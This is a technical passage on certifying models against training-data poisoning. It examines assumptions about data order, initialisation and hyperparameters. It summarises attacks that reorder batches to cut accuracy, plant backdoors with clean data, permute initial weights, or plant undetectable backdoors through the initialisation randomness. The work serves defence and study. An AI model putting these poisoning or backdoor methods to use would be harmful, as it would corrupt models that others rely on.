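A weaker claim is that, for each order, the label change does not alter the class predicted by the model trained in that order. This holds for 20 of the 24 orders. It would help a developer who wants to know whether the training recipe is generally sensitive to poisoning, but not someone who has deployed the class-1 model and plans to retrain with a fresh shuffle, because the new order may produce a class-0 model that is equally stable.

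### Three ways to cover every order

Sosnin and colleagues give no figures for how much harder certification becomes when the data order is not fixed, so the estimates here are this report's own. The estimates cover three methods: running the certifier on every order, bounding each step for any possible batch, and letting a solver choose the order.

| Method | Work compared with one fixed order | Range of θ for the four samples, unchanged data |
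|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | One certified run for every order | 0.1875 to 0.75 |
| Order-free bound | N/b times as many gradient bounds | 0 to 0.9375 |
| Assignment variables | N extra 0-or-1 variables per step, and a larger program | 0.1875 to 0.75 |

**Enumeration.** If b divides N, one epoch has

N! / (b!)^(N/b)

different orders. The numerator counts all sequences of samples, and the denominator corrects for sequences that differ only within batches. For 100 samples in batches of ten, the formula gives about 10⁹². If the program reshuffles before every epoch, the count for the whole run is this number raised to the power of the number of epochs. Even the tiny half-moons run, with two batches per epoch for seven epochs, has about 2 × 10³⁷ orders per epoch and more than 10²⁶⁰ in all.

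Enumeration adds no looseness, since the certifier can check the property on each order's box separately. It becomes practical if the developer restricts the orders in advance. A developer who stores ten shuffles and commits to using only those for retraining needs ten certified runs. If retraining could use any order, certifying ten randomly drawn shuffles would support only a statistical claim about the others.

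**The order-free bound.** The certifier can instead assume at each step that the batch might consist of any b samples in the dataset. For each parameter, the upper bound on the average gradient becomes

(1/b) · (sum of the b largest upper gradient bounds among all N samples),

and the lower bound uses the b smallest lower bounds. To allow for n replacements as well, the certifier sums only the b − n largest and adds nκ. It now has to bound the gradients of all N samples at every step instead of b of them. For the household electricity run, with about two million samples in batches of 10,000, that is 200 times the work. The whole run would still be feasible on a large enough machine, so looseness is the greater problem.

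The bound does not track which samples training has already used. In the four-sample example, it allows label 1 at all four steps, although only two samples have that label, and so reaches 0.9375. Even this figure requires first simplifying the update to ½θ + ½y. Without that simplification, plain interval arithmetic gives a box from −1.5625 to 2.5, even when the data are unchanged.

The effect is severe in larger datasets. Suppose the gradients for one parameter are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and training draws batches of 1,000 from 10,000 samples. A random batch's average is typically within about 0.03σ of the overall average. At every step, however, the order-free bound must allow for a batch made up of the 1,000 largest gradients, whose average is about 1.75σ above the overall average.

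A formula in Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explains why this is so much wider than the truth. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch training described earlier.) They expand one epoch in powers of the learning rate. If Lⱼ is the loss on batch j and θ₁ the parameter vector at the start of the epoch, the parameters at the end are

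θ₁ − α · Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + α² · Σⱼ Σₖ<ⱼ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + smaller terms.

The sum multiplied by α includes every batch once, so it is the same in any order. Order affects only the α² term, in which each batch interacts with the batches before it. In the order-free bound, however, the effect of order is proportional to α, so the bound overstates that effect more as the learning rate shrinks. For the four samples, the order-free range is 1.7 times as wide as the true range at a learning rate of 0.5, and about 100 times as wide at 0.01 (0.039 compared with 0.0004).

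For unlearning, the order-free bound covers every deletion without a separate allowance, because any batch of b samples drawn after a deletion is also a batch of b samples from the original dataset. This holds whether the remaining samples move up to fill the gap or are reshuffled. Only a last batch with fewer than b samples needs attention, because the average of the few largest gradients is higher than the average of the b largest.

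**Assignment variables.** An exact program can treat the order as one more unknown. For each sample i and step t, it gets a variable aᵢₜ that equals 1 if sample i is in batch t and 0 otherwise. In each epoch every sample must appear once, and every batch must hold b samples. The update becomes

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (α/b) · Σᵢ aᵢₜ · gᵢₜ,

where gᵢₜ is the gradient of sample i at step t and the sum covers the whole dataset. This describes the problem without any looseness, provided the program covers the full run and the solver finishes.

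The program grows in two ways. It needs assignment variables, which would number 128 × 14 = 1,792 for the half-moons run. More importantly, it must include a forward and backward pass for every sample at every step, since any sample might be in the batch. With a dataset of 60,000 samples, the earlier example of a network with 100 hidden neurons would need six billion 0-or-1 variables instead of ten million.

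Letting the assignment variables take fractional values would make the program easier to solve. In the four-sample example, this does not loosen the bounds, because θ is a weighted sum of the labels and its extremes occur at whole-number assignments. For networks, it may loosen them. Even for the linear half-moons model, allowing fractional values made the full-run bounds about 13 times wider.

### Full batches

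The problem disappears if every batch contains the whole dataset. The counting formula gives N!/N! = 1, so there is only one order, and shuffling the data changes only rounding. For the same reason, deleting a sample makes every batch one sample smaller without moving any other sample between batches, as the removal rule describes.

Four full-batch steps on the four samples give θ = 0.46875 regardless of the order of the samples. Changing one label by 0.2 moves the result by at most 0.047, compared with 0.1 for batches of one, because each full-batch step averages that label with the other three.

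Sosnin and colleagues computed certificates for flipped labels on MNIST with all 60,000 images in every batch, so these certificates depend on the initialisation and the hyperparameters but not on the data order. Full-batch training requires more computation per step, because each step goes through the whole dataset, and it is rare for large networks.

Batches smaller than the full dataset, even large ones, do not have this property. The half-moons run had 10³⁷ orders with only two batches per epoch.

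### An attacker who cannot see the shuffle

A certifier that keeps one order can still exploit the attacker's ignorance of that order. If the program shuffles the data after the attacker has acted, the statistical bound that Sosnin and colleagues suggest can replace the worst-case budget for each batch, though they give no worked example.

If 20 of 10,000 samples are poisoned and a shuffle splits the data into ten batches of 1,000, each batch gets two poisoned samples on average. The number in a given batch follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement and here is very close to 20 independent draws with a one-in-ten chance each. The probability that a particular batch gets more than eight is about 0.006%, so the probability that any of the ten batches does is at most about 0.06%, which is below 0.1%. With a limit of seven, the same calculation gives about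 0.4%, which is above 0.1%.

The certifier can therefore use a budget of eight changed samples per batch instead of 20. Under the replacement rule, the changed samples can directly shift the average gradient by up to 2nκ/b, so the limit falls from 0.04κ to 0.016κ at each step. Over an epoch, the certifier allows for 80 changed samples instead of 200, although there are actually only 20.

If the program reuses a single shuffle for all epochs, the risk with a budget of eight stays at the original 0.06%. Each new shuffle gives the poisoned samples another chance to cluster, so reshuffling every epoch for 50 epochs raises the risk to as much as 3%. Increasing the budget to ten lowers it to about 0.04%.

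The certifier still follows the order that the program drew. If the attacker fixes the poisoned dataset before the draw, the certifier has at most a 0.06% chance of issuing a false certificate. This guarantee doesn't imply that the prediction would be the same under another order. It also doesn't imply that the prediction is safe against every poisoned dataset at once, since for any given order some dataset puts all 20 changes into one batch.

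The guarantee also depends on how the pipeline shuffles the data. If the program reads records in the order they were collected, 20 records from one contributor may sit next to each other and enter the same batch. Shuffling only within small sections of a large file has much the same effect. A predictable seed also invalidates the guarantee.

Knowing the training order also matters for other attacks. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) studies secure multi-party computation, in which several parties train a model together without revealing their data to one another. It classifies attacks by whether they require knowledge of the training order, and reports that privacy attacks without this knowledge cannot leak arbitrary training examples.

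### Attacks that choose the order

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can do serious damage by controlling only the order of the training data, without changing any records or labels. The attack code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that draws the random samples. In their black-box version, where the attacker cannot see the model, the code trains a substitute model on the data that passes through during the first epoch. After that, it ranks the data by the substitute's loss and feeds them to the real model in a harmful order, such as from low loss to high.

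An attacker can interfere with data order in three ways. Batch reordering changes only the sequence of batches. Batch reshuffling also changes which samples share a batch. Batch replacement lets samples repeat or drop out. For 100 samples in batches of ten, the attacker has 3.6 million possibilities with reordering, about 10⁹² with reshuffling, and even more with replacement.

The attack did more damage when the attacker had more of that freedom. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the normally trained network reached a test accuracy of 90.5%. Reordering whole batches of 32 reduced this to between 78% and 80%. With reshuffling, accuracy peaked at between 26% and 31% in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing, and was little better than guessing afterwards. Reordering hardly affected a news classification model, but three of the four reshuffling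 strategies lowered its accuracy by 25 percentage points or more.

In one run, the attacker reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, and accuracy was still three points lower at epoch 100.

Replacement also allowed an attacker to plant a backdoor with clean data. The attacker computes the gradient that a poisoned batch would produce, then searches for genuine samples whose combined gradient resembles it. With access to the model and a large flag-like trigger, the attack succeeded on 91% of triggered images, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning with altered images. Results varied widely between target classes. With a trigger made of white lines, the success rate was at most 34%, compared with about 10% by chance.

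The usual training-time certificates do not address attacks on how training data is ordered or sampled. An attacker who only reorders the data leaves the dataset unchanged, so even a budget of n = 0 covers the change to the data. With that budget, the certifier's box has zero width, and every prediction counts as stable for a run that follows the attacker's order, however bad the model is. The order-free bound would cover reordering and reshuffling, but not replacement, where a batch may contain the same sample many times. To cover replacement, the certifier would have to use the single largest gradient bound in the dataset instead of the average of the b largest.

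*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses the attack theoretically for problems in which some variables minimise a function while others maximise it. Its convergence guarantees hold with certainty for every sequence of permutations an adversary might choose. They bound how well the final iterate solves the optimisation problem, but do not track an interval for each parameter. They show that guarantees against chosen orders are possible when the problem has enough mathematical structure. The analysis also supports the observation that reshuffling attacks slow training.

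More recent experiments made a much smaller intervention and found a much smaller effect. In *Let the Neurons Die* (September 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues placed up to 100 chosen images at the start of training on the 60,000 MNIST images. Their attack exploits the fact that a ReLU neuron with a negative input passes on no gradient and may never recover. For each position, the attack tries unused images from a pool of 5,000 and picks the one that most reduces the sum of the weights in a chosen layer. The rest of the data follows as usual.

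After five epochs, test accuracy was 95.04% with 100 ordered images and 95.93% without the attack. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, and accuracy also varies between ordinary runs with different data orders, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.89-point difference the attack caused. The damage also did not increase steadily with the number of ordered images, since 50 did less damage than 20 after five epochs.

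The same authors obtained far larger losses by adding 200 synthetic images to a training set that the victim then shuffled, so the attacker needed no control over the order. Most of these runs ended at 86% to 88%. But inserting images changes the number of records, so comparing the poisoned run with a clean one is complicated by the shifting positions described above.

As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. This would also help with certification. If a developer commits to a dataset before drawing an unpredictable seed from a source that others can check, no contributor can have tailored a record to the shuffle, which provides the secrecy that the probabilistic budget depends on. The training machine must also follow the drawn order, which an auditor could confirm from a log of the index sets. The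 fixed seed of 1 that Li and colleagues used in their experiments is good for reproducibility but would be easy for an attacker to guess.

### Poisoning that reacts to the model

So far the attacker has changed the dataset before training. In adaptive (or dynamic) poisoning, data arrive while the model is learning, as with user feedback, and the attacker can watch the model and decide what to send next.

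An attacker who knows all the data gains nothing by adapting during a completely fixed training run, because they can simulate the run and plan every reaction in advance. In their paper on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues therefore include attackers who adapt their aims during training in their white-box setting. However, their exact program does not cover an attacker who alters the same record differently in each epoch, whereas the interval method, with its per-batch budget, does.

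When the order is random, an attacker who watches training can change the result more, on average, than one who must choose a sample in advance. Suppose the program shuffles the four samples and an attacker may change one label by 0.2. If the attacker must pick the sample before the shuffle, the change moves θ by 0.047 on average. An attacker who can count the samples as they arrive and change the last one always moves θ by 0.1.

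Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed a certificate for this situation. They describe earlier certificates, including the 2024 method by Sosnin and colleagues, as limited to attackers who poison the data all at once. Their setting also differs from that of Sosnin and colleagues. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned point with probability ε and otherwise a random point from the clean distribution, so there is no list of samples with fixed positions. The attacker sees the whole history of the parameters and can send any point within a permitted set.

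The certificate bounds the attacker's long-run average gain. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. Choose any function λ(θ), and find a number C such that

(expected value of λ(θ′)) + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) ≤ C

for every θ and every point the attacker could send. Then the average damage over time cannot exceed C. When one adds up this inequality over many steps, the λ terms cancel except for the first and the last. Divided by the number of steps, what remains of them tends to zero as long as λ stays bounded along the run. The function λ acts as a running account: an attacker may accept less damage now to reach a more vulnerable state later, but λ has already charged for that state.

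The one-parameter model gives a simple case. Its update is θ′ = ½θ + ½y. Let clean labels be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let ε be 0.1, and let the attacker send any label between 0 and 1 in order to make θ large. With ℓ(θ) = θ and λ(θ) = 2θ, the terms in θ cancel, and the left-hand side is

0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · (attacker's label) ≤ 0.55.

The long-run average of θ is therefore at most 0.55, whatever the attacker does and wherever training started. The bound is exact, since an attacker who always sends 1 achieves it.

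For realistic models, a good λ is hard to find. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, which let them compute the bound by convex optimisation for estimating a mean, and through further relaxations for linear classifiers. In tests on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the certified loss. They also applied the method to a linear reward model trained on HelpSteer, a dataset of ratings used to make language models more helpful.

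The guarantee does not depend on a particular order, but it concerns an average over training that continues indefinitely, so it does not certify that a given model classifies a given input correctly after a given number of steps. It also requires knowledge of the clean data distribution, which Bose and colleagues approximate with related datasets when they design a defence. They leave deep networks to future work.

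## Fixed initialisation: why a range of starting points makes the bounds loose

Under the fixed-initialisation assumption, training on every dataset in T(D) starts from the same parameter values θ₀ as the nominal run, so differences between runs cannot come from different random initialisations. The first constraint in Sosnin and colleagues' optimisation form of Abstract Gradient Training requires only that θ₀ lie in an initial set Θ₀, which may contain many points. Their interval algorithm, however, starts from a single point, because line 3 sets both limits of every parameter to the same value. *MIBP-Cert* also starts from one point and states its certificate for given initial parameters.

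Changing line 3 to a range of starting points would be easy, because the soundness proof requires only that the first box contain the starting point. The remaining lines would run as before, at the same speed. For the interval method, the only disadvantage of an uncertain starting point is therefore looser bounds.

### Four samples and an uncertain start

In the four-sample example with batches of one, training from a general starting value s gives

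θ = s/16 + y₁/16 + y₂/8 + y₃/4 + y₄/2,

because each of the four steps halves the influence of the start. If s can be anything from −1 to 1, the result moves by at most 0.0625 in either direction. Plain interval arithmetic multiplies the radius by 1.5 at each step instead of halving it, so the radius grows from 1 to about 5.06, which is 81 times too much.

| What can vary | True range of θ | Range in plain interval arithmetic | Is θ always above 0.5? |
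|---|---|---|---|
| One label, by up to 0.2 | 0.525 to 0.725 | −0.1875 to 1.4375 | Yes |
| The start, from −1 to 1 | 0.5625 to 0.6875 | −4.4375 to 5.6875 | Yes |
| Both | 0.4625 to 0.7875 | −5.25 to 6.5 | No |

When only the start varies, the model always predicts class 1. Interval arithmetic fails to prove this, but a tighter method would succeed. When the label can change as well, no method can certify class 1 because the claim is false. For example, if training starts at −1 and the last label drops from 1 to 0.8, θ ends at 0.4625. The margin of 0.125 is larger than either the label's effect of 0.1 or the start's effect of 0.0625, but smaller than their sum.

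A developer who widens the starting box and loses the certificate can't tell from the box which of these has happened. Retraining from a few starts in the range, with a few of the permitted data changes, may settle the question, because one run that breaks the property disproves the stronger claim. In the example, the claim about both changes becomes true again if the start must lie strictly between −0.4 and 0.4.

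Smaller training steps do not make the bounds tight. Over T steps with learning rate α, the starting point's true influence is multiplied by (1 − α)ᵀ, while the interval radius is multiplied by (1 + α)ᵀ. At a learning rate of 0.01, the true influence takes 276 steps to shrink as much as it does in four steps at 0.5, and by then interval arithmetic overstates it by a factor of about 250. After 1,000 steps at 0.01, that factor is almost 500 million.

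### When the box contains the optimum

Lorenz and colleagues explain this growth with a convergence argument. They consider full-batch gradient descent on a loss J with a single optimum θ*, bounded gradients and a learning rate λ that falls over time. Following a proof by Léon Bottou for ordinary training, they track the squared distance to the optimum, hₜ = (θₜ − θ*)². One update changes it by

hₜ₊₁ − hₜ = −2λ(θₜ − θ*) · ∇J(θₜ) + λ²(∇J(θₜ))².

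The assumptions bound the last term. In a single run, the first term is negative because the gradient points away from the optimum and training moves in the opposite direction.

A certifier has to replace θₜ with the box Θₜ, and θ* with a set Θ*, since each permitted dataset can have its own optimum. The first term is certain to be negative only while Θₜ and Θ* do not overlap. Once they overlap, interval multiplication gives a range containing both positive and negative values, and the proof of convergence no longer holds.

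A wide starting box can contain the optimum before training begins. If all four samples are in every batch, the optimum is the average label, 0.5. The box from −1 to 1 contains it, so the first step at a learning rate of 0.5 widens the box in both directions, to −1.25 and 1.75. A box of the same width that runs from −3 to −1 first moves towards the optimum, to −2.25 and 0.75. It then contains the optimum, so the next step widens it in both directions.

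For neural networks, a range of starting points also loosens the bounds at the first training step. Developers usually draw initial weights from a distribution centred on zero, so a box covering the possible draws includes both signs for every weight. Each hidden neuron's input interval then contains zero for every training sample, and the certifier must use [0, 1] for the slope of its activation. The output-side weights can also have either sign, so the gradient intervals for the hidden weights include both signs. Every hidden weight with a non-zero gradient interval therefore gets a wider range in both directions, whatever the data are.

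*MIBP-Cert* avoids part of this by solving each training step exactly. Its solver accounts for the same θ appearing in both the old parameters and the gradient. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the first term is then negative for each pair of a current parameter vector and an optimum. The bounds can shrink, and the paper reports no divergence in practice. In the one-parameter example, an exact full-batch step shrinks the box from [−1, 1] to [−0.25, 0.75].

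With several parameters, however, drawing a new box after each exact step can still make the bounds diverge. Take three parameters and the loss

½(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃²) + 0.9(θ₁θ₂ + θ₁θ₃ + θ₂θ₃),

which is convex and has its optimum at zero. At a learning rate of 0.5, the update for the first parameter is

new θ₁ = 0.5θ₁ − 0.45θ₂ − 0.45θ₃,

and the other two have the same form. If all three parameters start between −1 and 1, the exact range of each after one step is −1.4 to 1.4. The next box is thus 1.4 times as wide, and so is every box after it relative to the one before. After ten steps the limits are about −29 and 29, although no real run has a parameter more than 0.8 from zero. Exact steps therefore do not guarantee stable boxes, even on a convex loss.

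### Experiments with different starting points

Lorenz and colleagues tested how the starting point of training affects the certificate. FullCert's certified accuracy was 75% on Two-Moons, a dataset of half-circles, and 60% on handwritten 1s and 7s when training started from scratch. The group also pretrained networks to various accuracies on 100 unperturbed samples, then began certified training from each resulting network with the same limits on changes to the data.

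Training runs that started closer to the optimum achieved higher certified accuracy. Once the pretrained model had reached the optimum, certified training no longer improved on pretraining alone. This is partly to be expected, because an accurate starting model needs less improvement from training, and the bounds widen at every training step. The attacker also could not tamper with the 100 pretraining samples. Every start in the experiment was a single point, so the results are evidence about where training should begin, but they do not measure how much a range of starting points loosens the bounds.

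Another experiment by the same group trained small networks on Two-Moons with ten random seeds and no pretraining. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy, alongside the means that *MIBP-Cert* later reported for its own method.

| Largest change per coordinate | FullCert | MIBP-Cert, mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% ± 3.6 | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% ± 4.4 | 82.0% |
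| 0.01 | 71.5% ± 11.2 | 81.4% |
| 0.1 | 36.7% ± 14.8 | – |

For larger changes, FullCert failed to converge from some starts and not from others. Each figure is an average over separate certificates, every one of which covers only its own start. (What a sample of seeds can prove about other seeds is a statistical question.)

*MIBP-Cert* reports standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 for its own method and concludes that its training is much more stable. However, the comparison may mix fractions with percentage points. The same table lists 0.10 for the 2024 interval method by Sosnin and colleagues at the 0.01 setting, where FullCert, which propagates similar intervals, has 11.2. If the small figures are fractions, MIBP-Cert's standard deviation would be five or six percentage points, and it would be more stable than FullCert only at the 0.01 setting, where its mean is also ten points higher.

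### Hidden units that can swap places

Even a perfect box around the reachable parameters would be of little use for a network with a wide range of starts. Consider a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = v₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂x).

The network computes f(x) = x with input weights w = (1, −1) and output weights v = (1, −1). It computes the same function with w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), because this only swaps the order of the hidden units.

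In the smallest box that contains both networks, each of the four weights can be anything from −1 to 1. This box includes a network whose weights are all 1, which outputs 2 at x = 1, and one with input weights of 1 and output weights of −1, which outputs −2. The box therefore allows every output from −2 to 2, although both original networks output 1.

Gradient descent preserves this symmetry because it applies the same rule to every hidden unit in a layer. If two units swap places at the start, they end up swapped, and the final predictions are the same. An initialiser that draws all units from the same distribution can produce them in any order. A layer of 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, all of which give the same function.

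Sosnin and colleagues propose polytopes as an alternative to boxes. Polytopes are shapes with flat faces that can record some of the relations between parameters. They help here but do not solve the problem, because they are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. On the line between the two example networks, w = v = (s, −s) with s from −1 to 1, and the network computes s²x. At x = 1, its output ranges from 0 to 1.

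The same holds for larger networks. A convex set that contains a trained network with its hidden units in every order also contains the average of those versions, in which every hidden unit has the same weights. If there is one hidden layer, the averaged network behaves like one with a single hidden unit, so in a two-class problem with one output it can separate the classes only by a straight line or a flat surface. A certificate has to hold for this network too, so a convex parameter bound that covers all orders can certify at most as many test points as correct as the best linear classifier gets right.

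Considering only starting points whose hidden units appear in a fixed order, for example by decreasing output weight, does not shrink the box. Every other starting point is a reordering of one of these and gives the same predictions, but a box cannot represent the ordering constraint, because the smallest box containing all pairs with v₁ ≥ v₂ is still the full square.

### Splitting the starting range

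A certifier can divide the starting range into pieces, run the interval algorithm on each and check the property every time. This is sound because every start lies in some piece. If the four-sample range from −1 to 1 is cut into k equal pieces, the final boxes together extend

0.0625 + 5/k

on either side of 0.625. The first term is the true effect of the start, and the second is looseness, which shrinks as k grows. With 81 pieces, the boxes stay above 0.5, and the certifier has proved class 1 for every start on unchanged data.

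Splitting works well for one parameter, but the number of pieces multiplies with each added parameter. The ten-parameter half-moons model would need about 10¹⁹ pieces at the same fineness. A network for MNIST with 100 hidden units has 79,510 parameters, and merely halving each parameter's range gives a number of pieces with almost 24,000 digits.

The certifier can save some of this work by treating hidden units as interchangeable. If it splits the range of one output weight per hidden unit at zero, 100 units give about 10³⁰ combinations of signs, but only 101 distinct cases, because only the number of positive output weights matters. The other weights in each case still have their full ranges, so the bounds remain loose.

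A normal distribution has no largest value, so an initialiser that uses one also has no finite range to split. A box that extends 5.7 standard deviations to each side of the mean contains all 79,510 values with probability 99.9%, and a certificate over that box would not cover the remaining 0.1% of draws.

### Bounding predictions instead of parameters

Hidden-unit symmetry matters much less if the certifier does not have to enclose the parameters in a box. The exact program of Sosnin and colleagues encodes training and testing together and solves directly for the worst prediction. In the example with two swapped networks, both starts give an output of 1 at x = 1, so the highest and lowest outputs are equal and the bound is exact.

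The published version fixes the initial parameters, but the program could instead treat them as variables with lower and upper limits. This would add no 0-or-1 variables. A rule that orders the hidden units could stop the solver from examining the same network many times with its units in different orders. But the program would be hard to solve, for three reasons.

With a known starting point, the solver can work out in advance which neurons are active on each unaltered sample in the first batch. If the starting point can lie anywhere in a wide range, almost every neuron could be active or inactive, so the solver has to branch, splitting the problem into cases and discarding those that cannot contain the worst outcome. *MIBP-Cert* reports that early epochs are typically faster because the parameter bounds are still tight, and a range of starting points would remove this advantage. In its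 tests with batches of 100, raising the permitted data change from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of branches in the first two steps from 116 to 174,552. Those tests kept the starting point fixed, but a range of starting points also makes neuron activity uncertain, which has the same kind of effect on the solver.

The program also needs limits on each neuron's input and each test score before the solver starts, and loose limits weaken its certificates. Sosnin and colleagues first compute these limits with interval-type methods, the kind that overstated the start's influence by a factor of 81, and then tighten them by solving smaller problems. For the test scores, they use one artificial input that can stand for any test point, so they solve two smaller problems in total instead of two per test sample. On the Iris flower dataset with eight replaced samples, the tighter limits made the certificate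 improve faster but had little effect on finding attacks.

Finally, their search for attacks depends on the fixed start. With a continuous range of starts, trying every combination of flipped labels is no longer exhaustive, because each combination can lead to infinitely many models.

The half-moons experiment in the 2025 framework gives a rough idea of how much a range of starting points adds to the running time. When Sosnin and colleagues cut the run into two windows, the second of which started from a box, the exact program took about 21 times as long as it did for the whole run from a single point. This model and those in the later paper on exact certification are linear, so they have no hidden units that could swap places.

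### Fine-tuning from a checkpoint

A fixed start is much more natural in fine-tuning, where a developer continues to train an existing model on new data. The starting parameters are saved in a file, called a checkpoint, which any later retraining can load. If someone asks the developer to delete a fine-tuning record, the developer can retrain without it from the same checkpoint.

Sosnin and colleagues tried this on scans of the retina. They pretrained a network to tell normal from abnormal scans but withheld one kind of abnormality, drusen, which are deposits under the retina. They added drusen scans in fine-tuning and assumed that an attacker might have altered some of them. They fine-tuned only the last layer of the network, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen.

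If the attacker could change only labels, certified accuracy fell to the pretrained model's level when about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, could be wrong. If the attacker could change only images, altering about 500 of them by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel pushed certified accuracy below that level. Beyond these points, the developer has no guarantee that fine-tuning on the new data is better than keeping the pretrained model.

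In a second experiment, the group pretrained a steering model on five driving videos and fine-tuned it on a sixth with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the sixth video, but the certified upper bound on that error rose with the number of labels an attacker could change.

Training only the last layer also prevents hidden units from swapping places, because the earlier layers are constant. A range of starting points for the last layer would then affect only a linear model. The steering experiment fine-tuned several layers, in which hidden units could swap places if the initialisation were not fixed.

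These certificates treat the checkpoint as given and cover only changes to the fine-tuning data. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) observe that pretraining datasets may also be untrustworthy and too large to check. A proof for both stages would first bound the effect of changed pretraining data and then start fine-tuning from the resulting box, which amounts to certifying one long run. If the four-sample run were the fine-tuning stage, an uncertainty of 0.1 in the checkpoint would actually move the result by 0.006, but plain interval arithmetic would add 0.5 to the bound.

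### Trust in the starting weights

Someone who controls the initial weights can damage a model without changing the data. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019), Grosse and colleagues rearranged the values within the initial weight matrices before training. Networks that normally exceed 98% accuracy on MNIST could then reach at most 50%, and accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, fell from over 90% to around 50%. The training loss did not look suspicious. Swapping whole hidden units is harmless, but this attack moves individual values between positions. Each matrix still contains the same numbers, so checking their average or spread would not reveal the attack.

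Earlier training can also produce a bad starting point. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) reports training a network first on MNIST images with random labels and then for 200 epochs with the correct ones. The longer the first phase lasted, the higher the network's test error and sensitivity were after the second. A developer who fine-tunes an unfamiliar checkpoint could face the same problem.

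Even ordinary choices of initial weights affect robustness. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a bound on how far altered test inputs can change a network's output, which depends on the size of the initial weights and the number of training epochs. If the loss is convex, the influence of the initial weights fades as training continues, as it does in the four-sample example. The result concerns attacks on a finished model, so it does not bound the effect of changed training data.

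The most worrying result is theoretical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor while running a prescribed training algorithm on prescribed data, by controlling only the randomness that acts as the initialisation. For the training method it studies, even someone who can inspect the whole model cannot detect the backdoor. The paper presents this as a proof of concept and leaves open how far it extends to other popular training algorithms.

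A certificate for a fixed initialisation gives no protection against these attacks. If a malicious θ₀ produces a backdoored model, the certifier can correctly prove that small changes to the data would not alter the model's predictions, including the ones the attacker wanted. A certificate over a range of initialisations that includes the malicious θ₀ would cover the attack, and a sound certifier will not issue one if the attack breaks the property.

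Using a seed from a source that others can check takes little effort and helps to secure random initial weights as well as the data order. If the initialisation program is also public, anyone can regenerate θ₀ and compare it with the weights the certifier used. A pretrained checkpoint is harder to check because regenerating it means repeating the whole pretraining run with the same data and settings.

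## Fixed hyperparameters: what happens when the data influence the training choices

The fixed-hyperparameter assumption permits any learning rate, batch size or number of steps, provided that changed data could not have led the developer to choose differently. Write h for the tuning procedure, which turns a dataset into hyperparameters. A certificate for the whole pipeline, tuning included, would have to prove that

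for every D′ in T(D), P holds of M(D′; h(D′)),

with the data order and initialisation fixed as before. Abstract Gradient Training and similar certifiers put the same h(D) in place of every h(D′).

This makes no difference if the developer sets the hyperparameters before seeing any data, for instance by copying a published recipe, or tunes them only on data that no attacker can change. The assumption fails when tuning uses data that may be poisoned, because h(D′) can then differ from h(D).

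A trusted validation set (held-out data for comparing candidate settings) does not by itself make tuning safe. Developers usually train a model with each candidate setting on the main training set and use the validation set only to score the models. Poisoned training samples change the models, and therefore their scores.

If the data influenced the choice of hyperparameters, the certificate still covers retraining with the stored values, but not repeating the tuning. A developer who deletes a record and retrains with those values may therefore get the certified predictions from a model whose learning rate still depends on that record.

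### A learning rate chosen on one label

In the four-sample example, training in batches of one on the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1 with learning rate α gives

θ = α + α(1 − α)².

Reducing the rate from the original 0.5 to 0.25 lowers θ from 0.625 to 0.391 and changes the class the model assigns from 1 to 0.

Suppose the developer tries both rates and keeps the one with the smaller squared error on a single validation label. The choice switches when that label is halfway between the two results, at about 0.508. With a label of 0.51, the developer keeps the rate 0.5 and the model predicts class 1, while with a label of 0.50, the developer keeps 0.25 and the model predicts class 0. An attacker who can move this label by 0.01 can change the predicted class without altering the training data.

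Suppose now that the validation label is trusted and stays at 0.51, but an attacker raises the last training label from 1 to 1.006. The result rises to 0.628 at rate 0.5 and to 0.392 at rate 0.25. The midpoint between these results is just above 0.51, so the developer chooses 0.25 and the final θ drops from 0.625 to 0.392. With the rate fixed at 0.5, changing one label by up to 0.2 could not change the class. The certificate is correct for that fixed run, but when the developer tunes the rate, a label change about 30 times smaller is enough to flip the prediction.

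This happens because selection is discontinuous. At a fixed rate of 0.5, moving the last label by δ moves θ by δ/2, so small changes have small effects. When the developer picks the best candidate, the choice stays the same until two scores tie, and then it switches completely. Here the switch moves θ by about 0.234, however small the change that triggered it. Both candidates have the same validation error at the tie, so the developer cannot detect the jump from the score. A fine grid of settings makes near-ties more likely, although neighbouring settings also tend to produce similar models.

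### Choices that do not look like hyperparameters

Many pipelines compute other training choices from the data, and developers may not think of these choices as hyperparameters. The table shows which kinds of data change can affect them.

| Training choice | Changed labels | Changed inputs | Removed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by principal component analysis | No effect | Can change it | Can change it |
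| Mean and spread used to normalise inputs | No effect | Can change it | Can change it |
| Class weights based on label counts | Can change it | No effect | Can change it |
| Number of steps per epoch | No effect | No effect | Can change it |
| Features selected by a trained model | Can change it | Can change it | Can change it |
| Early stopping | Can change it | Can change it | Can change it |

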